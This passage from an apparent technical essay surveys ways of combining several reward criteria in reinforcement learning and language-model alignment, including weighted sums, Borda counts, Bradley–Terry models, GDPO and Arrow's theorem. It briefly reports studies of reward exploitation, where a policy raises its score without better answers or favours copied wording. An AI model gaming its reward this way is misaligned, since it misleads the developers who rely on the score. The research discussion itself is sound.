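| True frontier | 10 | 801.8 |

Hypervolume is the area covered by the solutions found, measured from a fixed poor result. It shows little of the difference between the methods, because the two extreme solutions alone cover nearly all of the area.

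As the geometry predicts, the linear rule found only the nearest treasure and the most valuable one, whose discounted scores for treasure and time are (1, −1) and (18.61, −8.64). How much this matters depends again on whether the goal is a good average. One solution it missed scores (6.78, −7.46). A submarine that went for the most valuable treasure in 33 per cent of runs, and the nearest in the rest, would average the same treasure score with a time penalty of only 3.5.

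Chebyshev scalarisation can in principle select any of the ten solutions, so the geometry alone doesn't explain why it found so few. This is probably partly because Q-learning builds up returns step by step, which works for sums but not for a maximum. Under the Chebyshev rule, the best next action can depend on the rewards the agent has already collected, which the algorithm ignores. Shah and Jeewa note that the method isn't guaranteed to reach a Pareto-optimal solution.

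Linear scalarisation did better than Chebyshev scalarisation in Four-Room, where an agent collects three kinds of shapes. With 64 sets of weights, it found 12 solutions and Chebyshev found 9 (the study's text gives 14 and 11). Its hypervolume was 71, compared with 49 for Chebyshev. The true frontier is unknown, so these numbers don't measure how much either rule missed. Pareto Q-learning couldn't handle the number of states. Two small problems are too few to establish which rule is better in general, but they show that replacing the weighted sum doesn't guarantee better coverage.

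Coverage also depends on when the developer applies the weights during training. Ambadkar, Panda and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, found that the criteria pulled the policy in opposing directions in 36 to 53 per cent of training steps. Adding the weighted signals at the start cancelled out 60 to 65 per cent of their total size. Their method calculates a separate update for each criterion, limits its size, and only then applies the weights. It still uses a weighted sum, but it beat earlier methods, including collections of 200 separately trained networks, on standard benchmarks. The benchmark results are better evidence than the amount of cancellation, because signals should cancel when an action is good for one criterion and equally bad for another of the same weight.

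### Transforming rewards before adding them

A developer who cares about each answer separately can also keep the sum and transform the scores first. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, proposed this for language models. They trained one Bradley–Terry reward model per criterion and replaced each reward *r_k* with a *log-sigmoid* of its distance from a reference reward:

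$$R(a) \;=\; \sum_k \log \sigma\big(r_k(a) - r_k^{\text{ref}}\big).$$

Under the Bradley–Terry model, σ(*r_k*(*a*) − *r_k*^ref) is the probability that a judge prefers *a* to the reference response on criterion *k*. If the judgements on different criteria are independent for a given response, these probabilities multiply, so the sum of their logarithms is the log-probability that the response beats the reference on every criterion. The reference reward is needed because Bradley–Terry rewards have an arbitrary zero point for each prompt.

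Suppose one response beats the reference 90 per cent of the time on both helpfulness and harmlessness, while another does so 45 per cent of the time on helpfulness and 99 per cent on harmlessness. Their raw Bradley–Terry rewards add up to the same total, because the second response's high harmlessness reward makes up for its low helpfulness. After the transformation, the total reflects the chance that a response is good on both criteria, which is 81 per cent for the balanced response and about 45 per cent for the other. With β equal to 1, the balanced response therefore gets a boost in training 1.8 times as large. These percentages assume that the two judgements are independent, but whatever the link between them, the balanced response is still more likely to be good on both, with a chance between 80 and 90 per cent, compared with 44 to 45 per cent for the other.

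The transformation can select a compromise that no weighted sum of the raw rewards would. If A, B and C have raw rewards of (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4), and the reference reward is 4 on both criteria, C gets −1.4 while A and B get −4.0. But if all these numbers are ten times smaller, C gets −1.39 while A and B get −1.35, so C loses, as it would under a weighted sum. This happens because the log-sigmoid curve is nearly straight over short distances, which makes the transformed sum behave much like an ordinary one. The noise in annotators' choices sets the unit of Bradley–Terry rewards, so less consistent annotators could shrink the rewards enough to make C lose.

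Wang and colleagues tested the method on public data about helpfulness and harmlessness. They used a polite refusal as the reference for harmlessness and the 85th percentile of the untuned model's rewards as the reference for helpfulness. They then used separate evaluator models to measure how often the trained chatbot did well on both criteria. The transformed sum beat the plain sum at every strength of the drift penalty. Models trained on the plain sum usually did badly on one criterion, and they got worse when allowed to drift far from the reference model.

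### The Borda count and the compromise

The Borda count instead gives a three-way tie. Accuracy ranks the answers A, C, B and brevity ranks them B, C, A, so each gets 2 points. Suppose the developer adds a fourth answer, D = (0.3, 0.3), which is worse than C on both criteria.

| | Points from accuracy | Points from brevity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| **B** | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| **C** | 2 | 2 | 4 |
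| **D** | 1 | 1 | 2 |

C now wins the Borda count. A Bradley–Terry model fit to the two rankings gives the same order, as the theorem about Borda scores implies. So the Borda count can select an option that no weighted sum can, but only because the rankings include D, an answer that nobody should want. Adding D would not change the winner under any weighted sum with positive weights.

The Borda count also does not measure whether C is a good compromise. If C scored 0.01 on both criteria and D scored 0.005, C would win by the same margin. If C scored 0.9 on both and D were absent, all three answers would still tie, although a weighted sum would choose C for any *w* between 0.1 and 0.9. Maskin defends Borda by treating the options ranked between two others as evidence of how far apart they are. This is reasonable when only rankings are available, but here the scores show the distances directly.

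### Where the weights come from

A developer can choose the weights by judgement, or train with many sets of weights and pick the result that looks best. The number of training runs in the second approach grows quickly as criteria are added. If the weights vary in steps of 0.1, as in the experiments by Shah and Jeewa, two criteria need 11 runs and seven would need 8,008.

People's choices can also supply the weights. This combines linear scalarisation with the Bradley–Terry model by assuming that the latent utility is itself a weighted sum:

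$$P(a \text{ over } b) \;=\; \sigma\Big(\sum_k w_k\,\big(s_k(a)-s_k(b)\big)\Big).$$

The scores are already known, so maximum likelihood estimates only the weights. If the weights are 2 for accuracy and 0.5 for brevity, judges value one point of accuracy as much as four of brevity, and an answer that is one point more accurate and equally brief wins 88 per cent of the time. The method assumes that each judge adds up the weighted scores before choosing. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) avoid this assumption in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* by letting judges answer that two options are incomparable.

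Taechoyotin and Acuna (2025), in *REMOR*, used such a fit to train a language model that reviews scientific papers. They scored each review on nine measures, such as how much criticism it contained and how closely its wording matched the paper's, and fitted the weights to people's choices between pairs of reviews. An ordinary fit made some weights negative, which they considered unreasonable, so they required positive weights. Matching wording then received a weight of 8.67 out of a total of 9, and criticism received 0.01. They also trained a model with equal weights and judged its reviews to be more substantive.

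People may have chosen reviews that engaged closely with the paper, and such reviews tend to repeat its words. The fitted weights would then reward repetition, which is much easier to produce than close engagement. Because the weights are fitted to predict choices between existing reviews, a weight that predicts well can still be a bad target for training.

Negative weights can also mean that a weighted sum is the wrong form for the reward. Suppose everyone prefers the compromise C to both A and B. No positive weights can reproduce these choices, but equal negative weights can, because C's scores have the lowest total of the three. The fitted reward would rank D above C, although D is worse on both criteria. Requiring nonnegative weights doesn't help, because the best fit then sets both to zero.

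The weights can also vary with the prompt, so that accuracy counts for more in a medical question than in a joke. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes one such reward model, ArmoRM. Its developers first train it to predict ratings on several criteria, then train a small *gating layer* with the Bradley–Terry loss to combine the predicted scores.

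Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) go further and train both kinds of reward model together in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (ICLR 2026). One language model feeds two output layers. The first produces a single Bradley–Terry reward and learns from comparisons, while the second predicts ratings for criteria such as correctness and verbosity. Training minimises the sum of the two losses. The comparisons and the ratings can come from different sets of responses, which is useful because comparisons are easier to collect.

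Both outputs improved on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model scores the better of two responses higher. With the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and 40,000 comparisons, the plain average of the predicted ratings scored 79.9, up from 66.0 when the ratings layer was trained alone. In a smaller model with the same number of comparisons, the Bradley–Terry output rose from 64.2 to 71.0. With a gating layer to set the weights, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 89.0, slightly above the 88.8 of a 70-billion-parameter model trained on the same ratings.

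Zhang and colleagues also tested whether a policy could exploit the rewards by raising its score without giving better answers. They used each reward model to pick the best of up to 405 responses to prompts unlike those in its training data, then scored the picks with a larger reward model in place of human judgement. Averaging the scores of separately trained Bradley–Terry and ratings models did worse than using the Bradley–Terry model alone, because the ratings model was weak. When the two were trained jointly, the larger model's scores kept rising as the number of responses grew, even when only the Bradley–Terry output was used to pick.

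They explain this with a theorem that a high Bradley–Terry reward guarantees a minimum average rating, up to an error term. The guarantee is weak because the theorem's assumptions bound both scores, and a large enough error term would make it true of any two bounded scores. The experiments are more convincing, and suggest that learning to predict separate ratings gives the shared model a better representation of quality, which would help the single reward even when no one adds the ratings up.

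## Criteria that share no common unit

Suppose a judge scores two answers on accuracy, measured as the share of their claims that are true, and on clarity, rated from 0 to 5. Answer X scores (0.9, 2) and answer Y scores (0.6, 3), so Y wins the unweighted sum by 3.6 to 2.9. Writing accuracy as a percentage changes the scores to (90, 2) and (60, 3), and X wins by 92 to 63. The ranks stay the same, with X first on accuracy and Y first on clarity, so the Borda count is a tie in both cases.

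The developer could undo the change by dividing accuracy's weight by 100. The problem is that a weighted sum needs a *common unit*, a fact about how much accuracy is worth one mark of clarity. A delivery company can compare fuel and time if it knows how much money an hour's delay costs. For accuracy and clarity, there may be no such fact, or nobody may know it.

### Rescalings that carry no information

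In 1970 Amartya Sen proposed a test for rules that combine scores. A rule passes if it orders the options the same way after every rewriting of the scores that leaves their information unchanged.

The transformations we can apply to scores without losing information depend on what the scores measure. *Theory Choice and Social Choice* (Okasha 2011) describes four kinds of scale. On an ordinal scale, only the order of the scores is meaningful, so we can apply any increasing function to them. On a cardinal scale, such as temperature in Celsius, the relative sizes of the gaps are also meaningful, so we can only multiply the scores by a positive number and add a constant. A ratio scale, such as length, has a real zero and allows only multiplication by a positive number. An absolute scale, such as a count, allows no change.

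The list also depends on whether a developer can rescale each criterion separately. The developer may multiply accuracy scores by 100 and leave clarity scores unchanged only if the two criteria share no common unit. Otherwise, the developer has to multiply both by the same number.

| Method | What it needs from each criterion | Changes that leave its order the same |
|---|---|---|
| Borda count | Ordinal: a ranking | Any increasing function, which can differ between criteria |
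| Bradley–Terry fit | Ordinal: the winner of each comparison | Any change that leaves the winners the same |
| Sum of standardised scores | Cardinal, without a common unit | A separate multiplier and constant for each criterion |
| Product of scores | Ratio scale, without a common unit | A separate multiplier for each criterion |
| Weighted sum | Cardinal, with a common unit | One multiplier for all criteria, and separate constants |

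GRPO *standardises* the total reward by subtracting the group's mean and dividing by the group's standard deviation. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (Yu, 2026) notes that, in training on groups of attempts, an advantage based on ranks within the group doesn't change under any increasing transformation of the outcomes, while GRPO's advantage is unchanged only when the outcomes are multiplied by a positive constant or shifted.

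The product of the scores doesn't need a common unit, but it does need each scale to have a real zero. X and Y tie at 1.8, and they still tie, at 180, when accuracy is a percentage. This is because X's accuracy is 50% higher than Y's, Y's clarity is 50% higher than X's, and the product treats equal percentage gains as equally good. But if the judge marks clarity from 1 to 6 instead of 0 to 5, the products become 2.7 for X and 2.4 for Y, so X wins.

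### Why finer scores do not escape Arrow's theorem

Sen proved that Arrow's theorem still holds when voters give cardinal scores instead of rankings, if nothing about one voter's scores is comparable with another's. Arrow's conditions carry over to scores almost word for word. Independence now requires the collective order of two options to depend only on the scores of those two.

Suppose X scores 0.9 on accuracy and Y scores 0.6. Multiplying by a positive number and adding a constant can turn these into any other two scores in the same order, such as 1,000 and 1. If this rescaling carries no information, the rule must treat both pairs alike, so it can use only the fact that X scores higher. The same holds for every criterion, so the rule can use only rankings, and Arrow's theorem applies.

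A third answer, Z, would make the cardinal information usable. If Z has an accuracy of 0, the accuracy gap between X and Y is a third of the gap between X and Z, and no permitted rescaling changes this fraction. But independence means the rule can't use Z when it orders X and Y. So a rule has to give up independence and measure gaps against other answers, get a comparison between the criteria from somewhere else, or let one criterion dictate the ranking.

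Okasha notes one partial exception. Separate ratio scales escape the theorem if no score can be negative, because percentage gains on different criteria are then comparable. Multiplying the scores together, for example, becomes a possible rule.

In 1980 the economist Kevin Roberts worked out which rules remain when voters' scores are comparable in some respect. If the scores share a unit, the only rules that satisfy conditions like Arrow's rank options by a weighted sum, ties aside. This supports weighted sums without Harsanyi's lotteries, but it assumes a common unit. If only levels are comparable, a 3 for accuracy is better than a 2 for clarity, but the sizes of gaps mean nothing. A rule that treats all criteria alike must then rank options by the score in one fixed position, such as the worst or the median, again ties aside.

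### The unit each method supplies

Any method that lets a gain on one criterion make up for a loss on another uses some exchange rate, even if nobody chose it. The Borda count treats one place in the ranking on one criterion as equal to one place on any other, and a sum of standardised scores does the same with standard deviations.

Both rates come from the comparison set. With only X and Y in the set, each criterion puts them one place apart in rank and two standard deviations apart in score, so both methods give a tie. Adding an answer Z that scores (0, 2.5), which is worse than Y on both criteria, makes Y win under both methods. The Borda count gives Y 3 points, X 2 and Z 1. With standardised scores, Z's zero for accuracy widens the spread on that criterion, so X's lead over Y in accuracy shrinks to 0.8 standard deviations, while Y's lead in clarity is 2.4. If Z scores (0.75, 0) instead,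 it is worse than X on both criteria, X's lead in accuracy becomes 2.4 and Y's lead in clarity 0.8, and X wins under both methods.

This is defensible if the set is a broad sample of possible answers, because the spread then reflects which differences are large by ordinary standards. Sixteen attempts by one model at one prompt are a much narrower sample, and their spread may mostly reflect what this model happens to vary.

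A developer can also fit a separate Bradley–Terry model to the choices made under each criterion and add up the utilities. Each utility is then measured relative to the noise in that criterion's choices. If the accuracy judge picks the more accurate of two answers 95 per cent of the time, and the clarity judge picks the clearer one 65 per cent of the time, the fitted utility gaps are 2.94 for accuracy and 0.62 for clarity. Accuracy therefore counts almost five times as much in the sum, perhaps only because it is easier to check.

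A perfectly consistent judge has no noise to serve as a unit. When a program compares two answers for length, the shorter one always wins, so only a penalty on large utilities keeps the fit finite. For a single comparison, in which option 1 beats option 2, the developer minimises

$$-\log\sigma(u_1-u_2) \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{2}\big(u_1^2+u_2^2\big),$$

where λ is the strength of the penalty. For any gap *g* between the utilities, the penalty is smallest when they are *g*/2 and −*g*/2, which makes it λ*g*²/4. Setting the derivative with respect to *g* to zero gives

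$$g \;=\; \frac{2}{\lambda\,(1+e^{g})}.$$

After a single win, the gap between the two answers' Bradley–Terry scores is about 0.67 when the regularization strength λ is 1, 2.13 when λ is 0.1 and 3.91 when λ is 0.01. These gaps are the same whether the answers differ by one word or a thousand. They depend only on λ, which the developer probably chose for other reasons, such as keeping training stable.

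With more options, the fit restates the ranking as numbers. If a consistent judge compares every pair of three answers once, the fitted utilities are evenly spaced, and adding them up over several criteria gives the Borda order, provided λ is the same for each criterion. With four answers, the spacing is slightly uneven. When λ is 0.1, the gaps from top to bottom are about 1.58, 1.42 and 1.58. Adding up these utilities is then a voting rule close to the Borda count, even though they look like measurements of quality.

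### Kuhn's criteria for choosing theories

Philosophers of science have argued about the same problem. Thomas Kuhn listed five criteria for a good scientific theory: accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness. Two scientists can accept all five and still choose different theories because they weight the criteria differently. Kuhn concluded that there is no neutral algorithm for choosing between theories. Okasha takes this to mean that many algorithms are acceptable and there is no good reason to single one out.

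Okasha treats each criterion as a voter that ranks the theories, and argues that Arrow's conditions are reasonable requirements here too. Arrow's theorem then implies that, with three or more theories, no acceptable algorithm exists for combining the rankings. This is a worse problem for the rationality of science than Kuhn's claim that there are many acceptable algorithms.

Okasha prefers Sen's solution, which is to use more information than rankings contain. One example is the *Akaike criterion*, which statisticians use to choose between models. It scores a model by the logarithm of its likelihood, which measures fit to the data, minus its number of adjustable parameters. A straight line with two parameters and a log-likelihood of −10 scores −12. A parabola with three parameters and a log-likelihood of −9.5 fits better but scores −12.5, so a statistician using the criterion would choose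 the line. Fit and number of parameters share a common unit here because statisticians derive the rate between them, one unit of log-likelihood per parameter, from the aim of predicting new data. Nobody has a comparable argument for the rate between an answer's accuracy and its clarity.

The other example is Bayesian reasoning, which multiplies a theory's prior probability by the probability of the evidence given that theory. Okasha proves that no version of this rule could satisfy the Pareto axiom, independence and non-dictatorship together if it used only the rankings of theories by these two probabilities. Extra information can make scores comparable, but many rules then satisfy Arrow's conditions, so scientists may still face Kuhn's problem of having no single correct rule.

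Stegenga (2015), in a reply also titled *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, objects that the escape is rarely available. Counting parameters works for statistical models, but when biologists in the 1940s debated whether genes were made of protein or DNA, neither theory had any parameters to count. Most criteria in most disputes give only rankings, which are not comparable with one another. Okasha (2015), in *On Arrow’s Theorem and Scientific Rationality*, largely agrees that the escape is rarely available. But he rejects Stegenga's further claim that two criteria must share a scale to be compared, because percentage gains are comparable even when each criterion has its own ratio scale.

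Michael Morreau instead challenged the condition of unrestricted domain. He argued that if one theory is simpler than another, it could not have been otherwise, so a rule need not handle cases where simplicity ranks them the other way. Okasha accepted the criticism but pointed out that Arrow's result also holds for many restricted sets of rankings. John Weymark then found that Arrow's other conditions can be met for two criteria without ties if one is fixed in this way, but that among any three theories, a single criterion then decides the order of at least one pair. According to *Convergence on the Kuhnian view of theory choice*, Nguyen noted in 2019 that Morreau's restriction has been proved to avoid the impossibility.

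*Theory choice with ordinal grading* (Boyer-Kassem, 2026) gives a practical reason to doubt that Morreau's point rescues theory choice. People want one rule that they can use for many sets of theories and criteria, even if the rankings are fixed in each case. This applies with more force to training, where the rule has to score a new group of answers for every prompt. Morreau's point therefore may not rescue rewards built from rankings either, even though an answer's length is as fixed as a theory's simplicity.

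Boyer-Kassem instead proposes grading every theory on every criterion with the same words, from Excellent to Poor. *Evaluating competing theories via a common language of qualitative verdicts* also uses shared grades to answer Okasha. With shared grades, infinitely many rules satisfy conditions similar to Arrow's, including independence. Boyer-Kassem favours *Majority Judgment*, which gives each theory its median grade and breaks ties by comparing the grades on either side of the median. Suppose an astronomer around 1600 grades Ptolemy's theory Good for accuracy, Good for consistency and Fair for simplicity, and Copernicus's theory Good, Bad and Very Good. Both medians are Good, and Ptolemy's theory wins because its other two grades, Good and Fair, are closer together than Copernicus's Bad and Very Good. If simplicity counts double, Copernicus's theory wins.

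Majority Judgment limits the effect of a single wrong grade, which would always shift an average. It never adds or subtracts grades, so it doesn't need a common unit, but it does need common levels. A "Good" for simplicity must represent the same level of quality as a "Good" for accuracy, which using the same word for both doesn't guarantee.

*Arrow’s theorem and theory choice* (2014) agrees with Okasha that missing information causes the impossibility, but denies that the rule's inputs are at fault. Sen's result gives some support to this view, because even cardinal scores don't help while independence prevents the rule from using them.

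### Uncertainty between moral theories

In 2016, the philosopher William MacAskill defended using the Borda count when people are unsure which moral theory is true. They can give each theory a *credence*, the probability that it is right, but they can't calculate an act's expected moral value if some theories only rank acts. MacAskill proposed treating the theories as voters and adding up their Borda scores for each act, weighted by credence.

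Suppose someone has 60 per cent credence in a theory that ranks three acts A, B, C and 40 per cent in one that ranks them B, C, A. As in the five-voter example, B wins the Borda count, here by 1.4 points to A's 1.2. Following the more credible theory would lead to A, which the other theory ranks last. MacAskill also rejected rules that always choose the Condorcet winner when there is one, because under such rules an act can stop being the best choice when the person becomes more confident in a theory that ranks it first.

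Anyone can change the Borda scores by describing one act as two, such as by splitting "pull the lever" into pulling it with the left hand and pulling it with the right. To address this, MacAskill weighted each act by how much of the space of possibilities it covers, so that splitting an act also splits its weight. This handles duplicates, but someone still has to decide how to measure the space.

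Other moral theories specify how much better one act is than another, but each in its own units. For these theories, Owen Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Toby Ord argued in 2020 for rescaling each theory's values to have the same variance across the acts, then averaging them weighted by credence. They held that this rescaling gives the theories equal influence, and proved that it has desirable properties that other ways of rescaling lack.

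The result can differ from the Borda count. Suppose the first theory gives A, B and C values of 10, 1 and 0, and the second gives those values to B, C and A. With equal variances and the same credences, A averages 0.52 and B 0.21, so A wins. Under the first theory, A is far better than B, which the ranking doesn't show. If only ranks are available, the two methods agree, because the Borda points from any complete ranking of the same options without ties have the same variance.

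Scaling criteria to equal variance shrinks the differences between ordinary options when one option is terrible. If a theory gives three acts values of 1, 0 and −100, the first two end up only 0.02 standard deviations apart. Without the third act, they would be 2 apart. Similarly, a safety criterion could lose its influence over ordinary answers if one answer in the group is catastrophic. Equal influence is also a doubtful goal if some criteria matter less than others, because rescaling can make a trivial difference in clarity look as large as a difference that matters.

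### Standardising each reward before adding

GRPO adds up the rewards for a response and then standardises the total. Rescaling the total therefore has no effect, but rescaling a single reward can change the result. *Decomposer* (2026), which trains a model to turn written music into programs, notes that a reward that varies a lot can dominate the total even when the others have substantial weights.

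Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, reverse the order. They standardise each reward within the rollout group and add the results afterwards:

$$A_i \;=\; \sum_k w_k\,\frac{r_{k,i}-\text{mean}(r_{k,1},\dots,r_{k,G})}{\text{std}(r_{k,1},\dots,r_{k,G})}.$$

A final standardisation over the whole training batch stops the advantages from growing as the developer adds more rewards.

The main argument for GDPO is that GRPO can lose distinctions between different combinations of rewards. Suppose a group has two responses, each scored on two yes-or-no rewards. If one response earns a single reward and the other earns none, GRPO gives them advantages of about 0.71 and −0.71 (using the standard deviation that divides by one less than the group size). GRPO gives the same advantages if the better response earns both rewards, while GDPO doubles them to about 1.41 and −1.41.

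GDPO also removes the effect of arbitrary units, but measuring each criterion in standard deviations can make a trivial difference count as much as an important one. If only the first of three answers in a group is correct, and their clarity marks are 3.0, 3.1 and 3.0, each criterion has one answer above two equal ones. Both gaps therefore become 2.1 standard deviations (calculated by dividing by the group size). With equal weights, the correct answer gets the same advantage as the wrong answer that is 0.1 marks clearer.

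In the experiments, GDPO usually did better than GRPO. One task was to call software tools correctly and in the right format. The correctness reward ran from −3 to 3 and the format reward was 0 or 1, so correctness could change a plain sum much more than format could. Over five runs with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, GDPO averaged 32.8 per cent accuracy and 80.7 per cent correctly formatted answers, compared with 30.2 and 76.3 per cent for GRPO. When Liu and colleagues removed the division by the standard deviation from GRPO, the model never learned the format.

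They also trained models to solve mathematics problems in at most 4,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. GDPO's lead was less uniform here, and GRPO was slightly more accurate on some tests. Cutting the weight of the length reward from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly changed how often the models exceeded the limit, and only a weight of 0.25 had a clear effect. Staying under the limit is much easier than solving the problem, so the models learned it first almost regardless of its weight. The weights a developer chooses may therefore not determine how the model trades one criterion against another as it learns.

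What worked better was to give the length reward only to correct answers. These are the results on AIME, a competition for strong high-school students, for a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model:

| | Accuracy | Answers over the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO, length rewarded separately | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GDPO, length rewarded separately | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GRPO, length rewarded only if correct | 53.3% | 29.2% |
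| GDPO, length rewarded only if correct | 57.7% | 12.3% |

With this change, a wrong answer gets a reward of 0, a correct long answer 1 and a correct short answer 2, so brevity can never make up for an error. This is close to what Okasha calls a *serial dictatorship*, in which one criterion decides and the next only breaks ties. A serial dictatorship meets all of Arrow's conditions except non-dictatorship, and it doesn't need a common unit. Dictatorship is also easier to accept among criteria than among people. Okasha objects that measurements contain noise, so a strict priority lets a tiny and perhaps accidental lead on the main criterion override everything else. This matters less when the main criterion is whether a mathematical answer is right, which a program can check, than when it is a judge's score to two decimal places.

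### Ranking policies by volume

The same problem arises when the voters are people with different reward functions. In *Policy Aggregation*, Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024) note that multiplying a person's rewards by a positive number doesn't change which policy is best for that person. An observer who infers the rewards from the person's behaviour therefore cannot recover their scale. Because the sum of several people's inferred rewards depends on arbitrary multipliers, they use voting rules instead.

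There are too many policies to rank one by one for a Borda count. With 20 states and two actions in each, there are more than a million deterministic policies and infinitely many that randomise. Alamdari and colleagues instead describe each policy by how often it takes each action in each state. The possible lists of frequencies form a solid shape with flat sides. A person's Borda score for a policy is the fraction of this shape's volume made up of policies the person likes less. The policy with the highest total score across people wins.

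In a case with one state and three actions, each of three people wants a different action, and a policy assigns each action a probability. Always taking the first action gives the first person a Borda score of 1 and the others 0. Taking each action a third of the time gives everyone 5/9, for the highest possible total of 1.67. If all three people used the same reward scale, every policy would have the same summed reward. If the first person's rewards then doubled, the sum would favour always taking the first action, but the Borda scores would stay the same.

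Alamdari and colleagues tested the rules on a simulated inspector who can visit only one of five warehouses at a time. In one version, five people each cared about a different warehouse, and the researchers deliberately put their rewards on different scales. The researchers measured inequality with the Gini index, where 0 means that everyone does equally well. Maximising the sum of rewards gave 0.44 and nearly ignored one person, while the Borda count gave 0.02. A rule that makes the lowest of the five volume scores as high as possible did slightly better than Borda. The comparison is a little unfair to sums, because the rewards being added had different scales but the outcomes were measured on a common scale from 0 to 1. The researchers did not test a sum of rewards that had first been put on that common scale. Like the Borda count, that sum would not be affected by the original differences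 in scale.

Volume, the share of policies that a given policy beats, is also a hidden unit, because it changes when an action is duplicated. Suppose the three-action example gains an exact copy of the first action, and the first person is equally happy with either version. A random policy now gives that person what they want half the time on average, so getting it a third of the time beats only 26 per cent of policies instead of 56. The highest total, 1.75, now comes from splitting the time between the other two people's actions and never taking either of the first person's. MacAskill's remedy would be to divide the first action's weight between the two copies, but that requires someone to notice that they are copies.

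## Options that cannot be ranked against each other

Even without a common unit, a developer can rank some answers. If one answer is both more accurate and clearer than another, it is better however the two criteria are weighted. Ranking is harder when each answer is better on one criterion, and for some of these pairs there may be no fact about which is better overall. The Borda count, the Bradley–Terry model and weighted sums still produce an overall comparison for such pairs.

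### Ties, ignorance and incomparability

Suppose a patient asks a chatbot about a frightening diagnosis. Answer F is frank and gives the survival statistics. Answer G is gentle, explains the treatment and leaves the statistics for later. A judge who won't pick either could have one of four reasons:

- *A tie.* The answers are equally good.
- *Ignorance.* One answer is better, or they are equally good, but the judge doesn't know which. More evidence might help, such as how patients coped after reading each answer.
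- *A missing common unit.* There is no fact about how much candour a given amount of kindness is worth. This alone doesn't rule out a ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* (2007) gives the example of a square, whose diagonal is plainly longer than its side, although the ancient Greeks had no number for how much longer.
- *Incomparability.* Neither answer is better, and they are not equally good either. More evidence would not help, because there is no ranking to discover.

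Ties and incomparability are easy to confuse, but they differ in what happens when someone improves one of the options slightly.

### The small-improvement argument

The philosopher Joseph Raz imagined a person choosing between a successful career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist. Neither seems better. If they were equally good, adding ten dollars to the salary of one would make it better than the other, but such a small raise doesn't seem to do that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces a similar argument about preferences to the 1950s, when R. Duncan Luce credited it to Howard Raiffa.

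For the two medical answers, let F+ be the frank answer with a typing error corrected. The argument has three premises:

1. F is not better than G, and G is not better than F.
2. F+ is better than F.
3. F+ is not better than G.

It follows that F and G are not equally good. If they were, F+, which is better than F, would also be better than G, contradicting premise 3. Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2022) point out in *The case for comparability* that this reasoning is valid as long as "at least as good as" is transitive and "A is better than B" means that A is at least as good as B but B is not at least as good as A.

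Most of the dispute is therefore about premises 1 and 3. A judge who merely can't tell which answer is better is not justified in asserting either premise.

### Why a single reward forces a ranking

A reward *r* represents a ranking if *r*(*a*) ≥ *r*(*b*) exactly when *a* is at least as good as *b*. No such reward exists if F and G are incomparable. Of any two real numbers, one is at least as large as the other, so the reward would make one answer at least as good as the other. Giving F and G the same reward doesn't help, because F+ must have a higher reward than F and so would also have a higher reward than G, contrary to premise 3.

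The proof applies to any way of calculating the number, including Borda scores, Bradley–Terry utilities and all weighted sums. For example, F+ is the frank answer F with a typing error corrected. Ranking the answers by candour gives F+, F, G, and ranking them by kindness gives G, F+, F. Without F+, the Borda count is a tie between F and G. With it, F+ gets 3 points, G gets 2 and F gets 1, so G ranks between two answers that differ only by a typing error. A Bradley–Terry fit to the same rankings gives F+, G and F utilities of about 0.76, 0 and −0.76, however trivial the correction. Under a weighted sum, F and G tie at no more than one exchange rate between candour and kindness, and at that rate F+ beats G.

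A single reward can still give the better option a higher number whenever one option is better, and order the remaining pairs arbitrarily. Alcantud, Bosi and Zuanon (2015), in *Richter-Peleg multi-utility representations of preorders*, note that the option with the highest such number is never worse than any other. Their results also imply that such a reward always exists when the options can be listed one by one, as finite texts can. But the numbers don't show which pairs had no ranking. If the reward is 3 for F+ and 2 for F, it could be 2.5 or 10 for G, and a policy trained with G at 10 would strongly favour G for no reason.

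### Vagueness, parity and full comparability

Broome argues in *Incommensurateness Is Vagueness* that hard cases are like borderline colours. Pure red is definitely redder than a reddish orange and bluish purple definitely isn't, but for some colours between red and purple there is no definite answer. Broome uses a theory of vagueness on which a vague word has many acceptable precise meanings, and a statement is definitely true if it is true on all of them. On each precise meaning of "better", F is better than G, worse than G or equally good, but which of these is true depends on the meaning. So neither answer is definitely better, but it isn't definitely true that neither is better. On this view, Premise 1 only seems true because people confuse "not definitely better" with "definitely not better".

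Broome once supported this with a *collapsing principle*: if X is definitely not better than Y, but Y is not definitely not better than X, then Y is definitely better than X. He now accepts a counterexample from the philosopher Luke Elson, who prefers holidays in large countries but otherwise doesn't care about size. Ireland is definitely not large, and France is a borderline case. So Ireland is definitely not a better destination than France, but whether France is better depends on whether it counts as large. The principle would make France definitely better, and therefore definitely large.

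Broome's other argument for vagueness is about gradual change. Jean-Paul Sartre described a student in wartime France who had to choose between staying with his mother and leaving to join the Free French. The case for leaving seems to grow steadily as the chance of reaching Britain rises. Vagueness explains this because leaving is better on more and more of the precise meanings of "better". If there were a range of chances in which leaving was definitely neither better nor worse than staying, nor equally good, the case for leaving would apparently stop growing there. Broome calls this evidence inconclusive because something other than vagueness could produce the gradual change.

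Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, accepts that some options are neither better nor worse than each other, nor equally good, but holds that they can still be comparable because they stand in a fourth relation, which she calls being *on a par*. She compares Mozart's creativity with that of a series of sculptors who improve in small steps from a very bad one to Michelangelo. Mozart is clearly better than the bad sculptor, so the two are comparable. Chang holds that a small difference in one respect can't make comparable things incomparable, so Mozart must be comparable with Michelangelo too.

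Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that "comparable" is vague, so the series resembles the ancient puzzle in which removing one grain at a time never seems to stop a heap from being a heap. This dispute matters little for reward design. If two options are on a par, neither is better and they are not equally good, so they count as incomparable in the sense used here, and no single reward can represent them.

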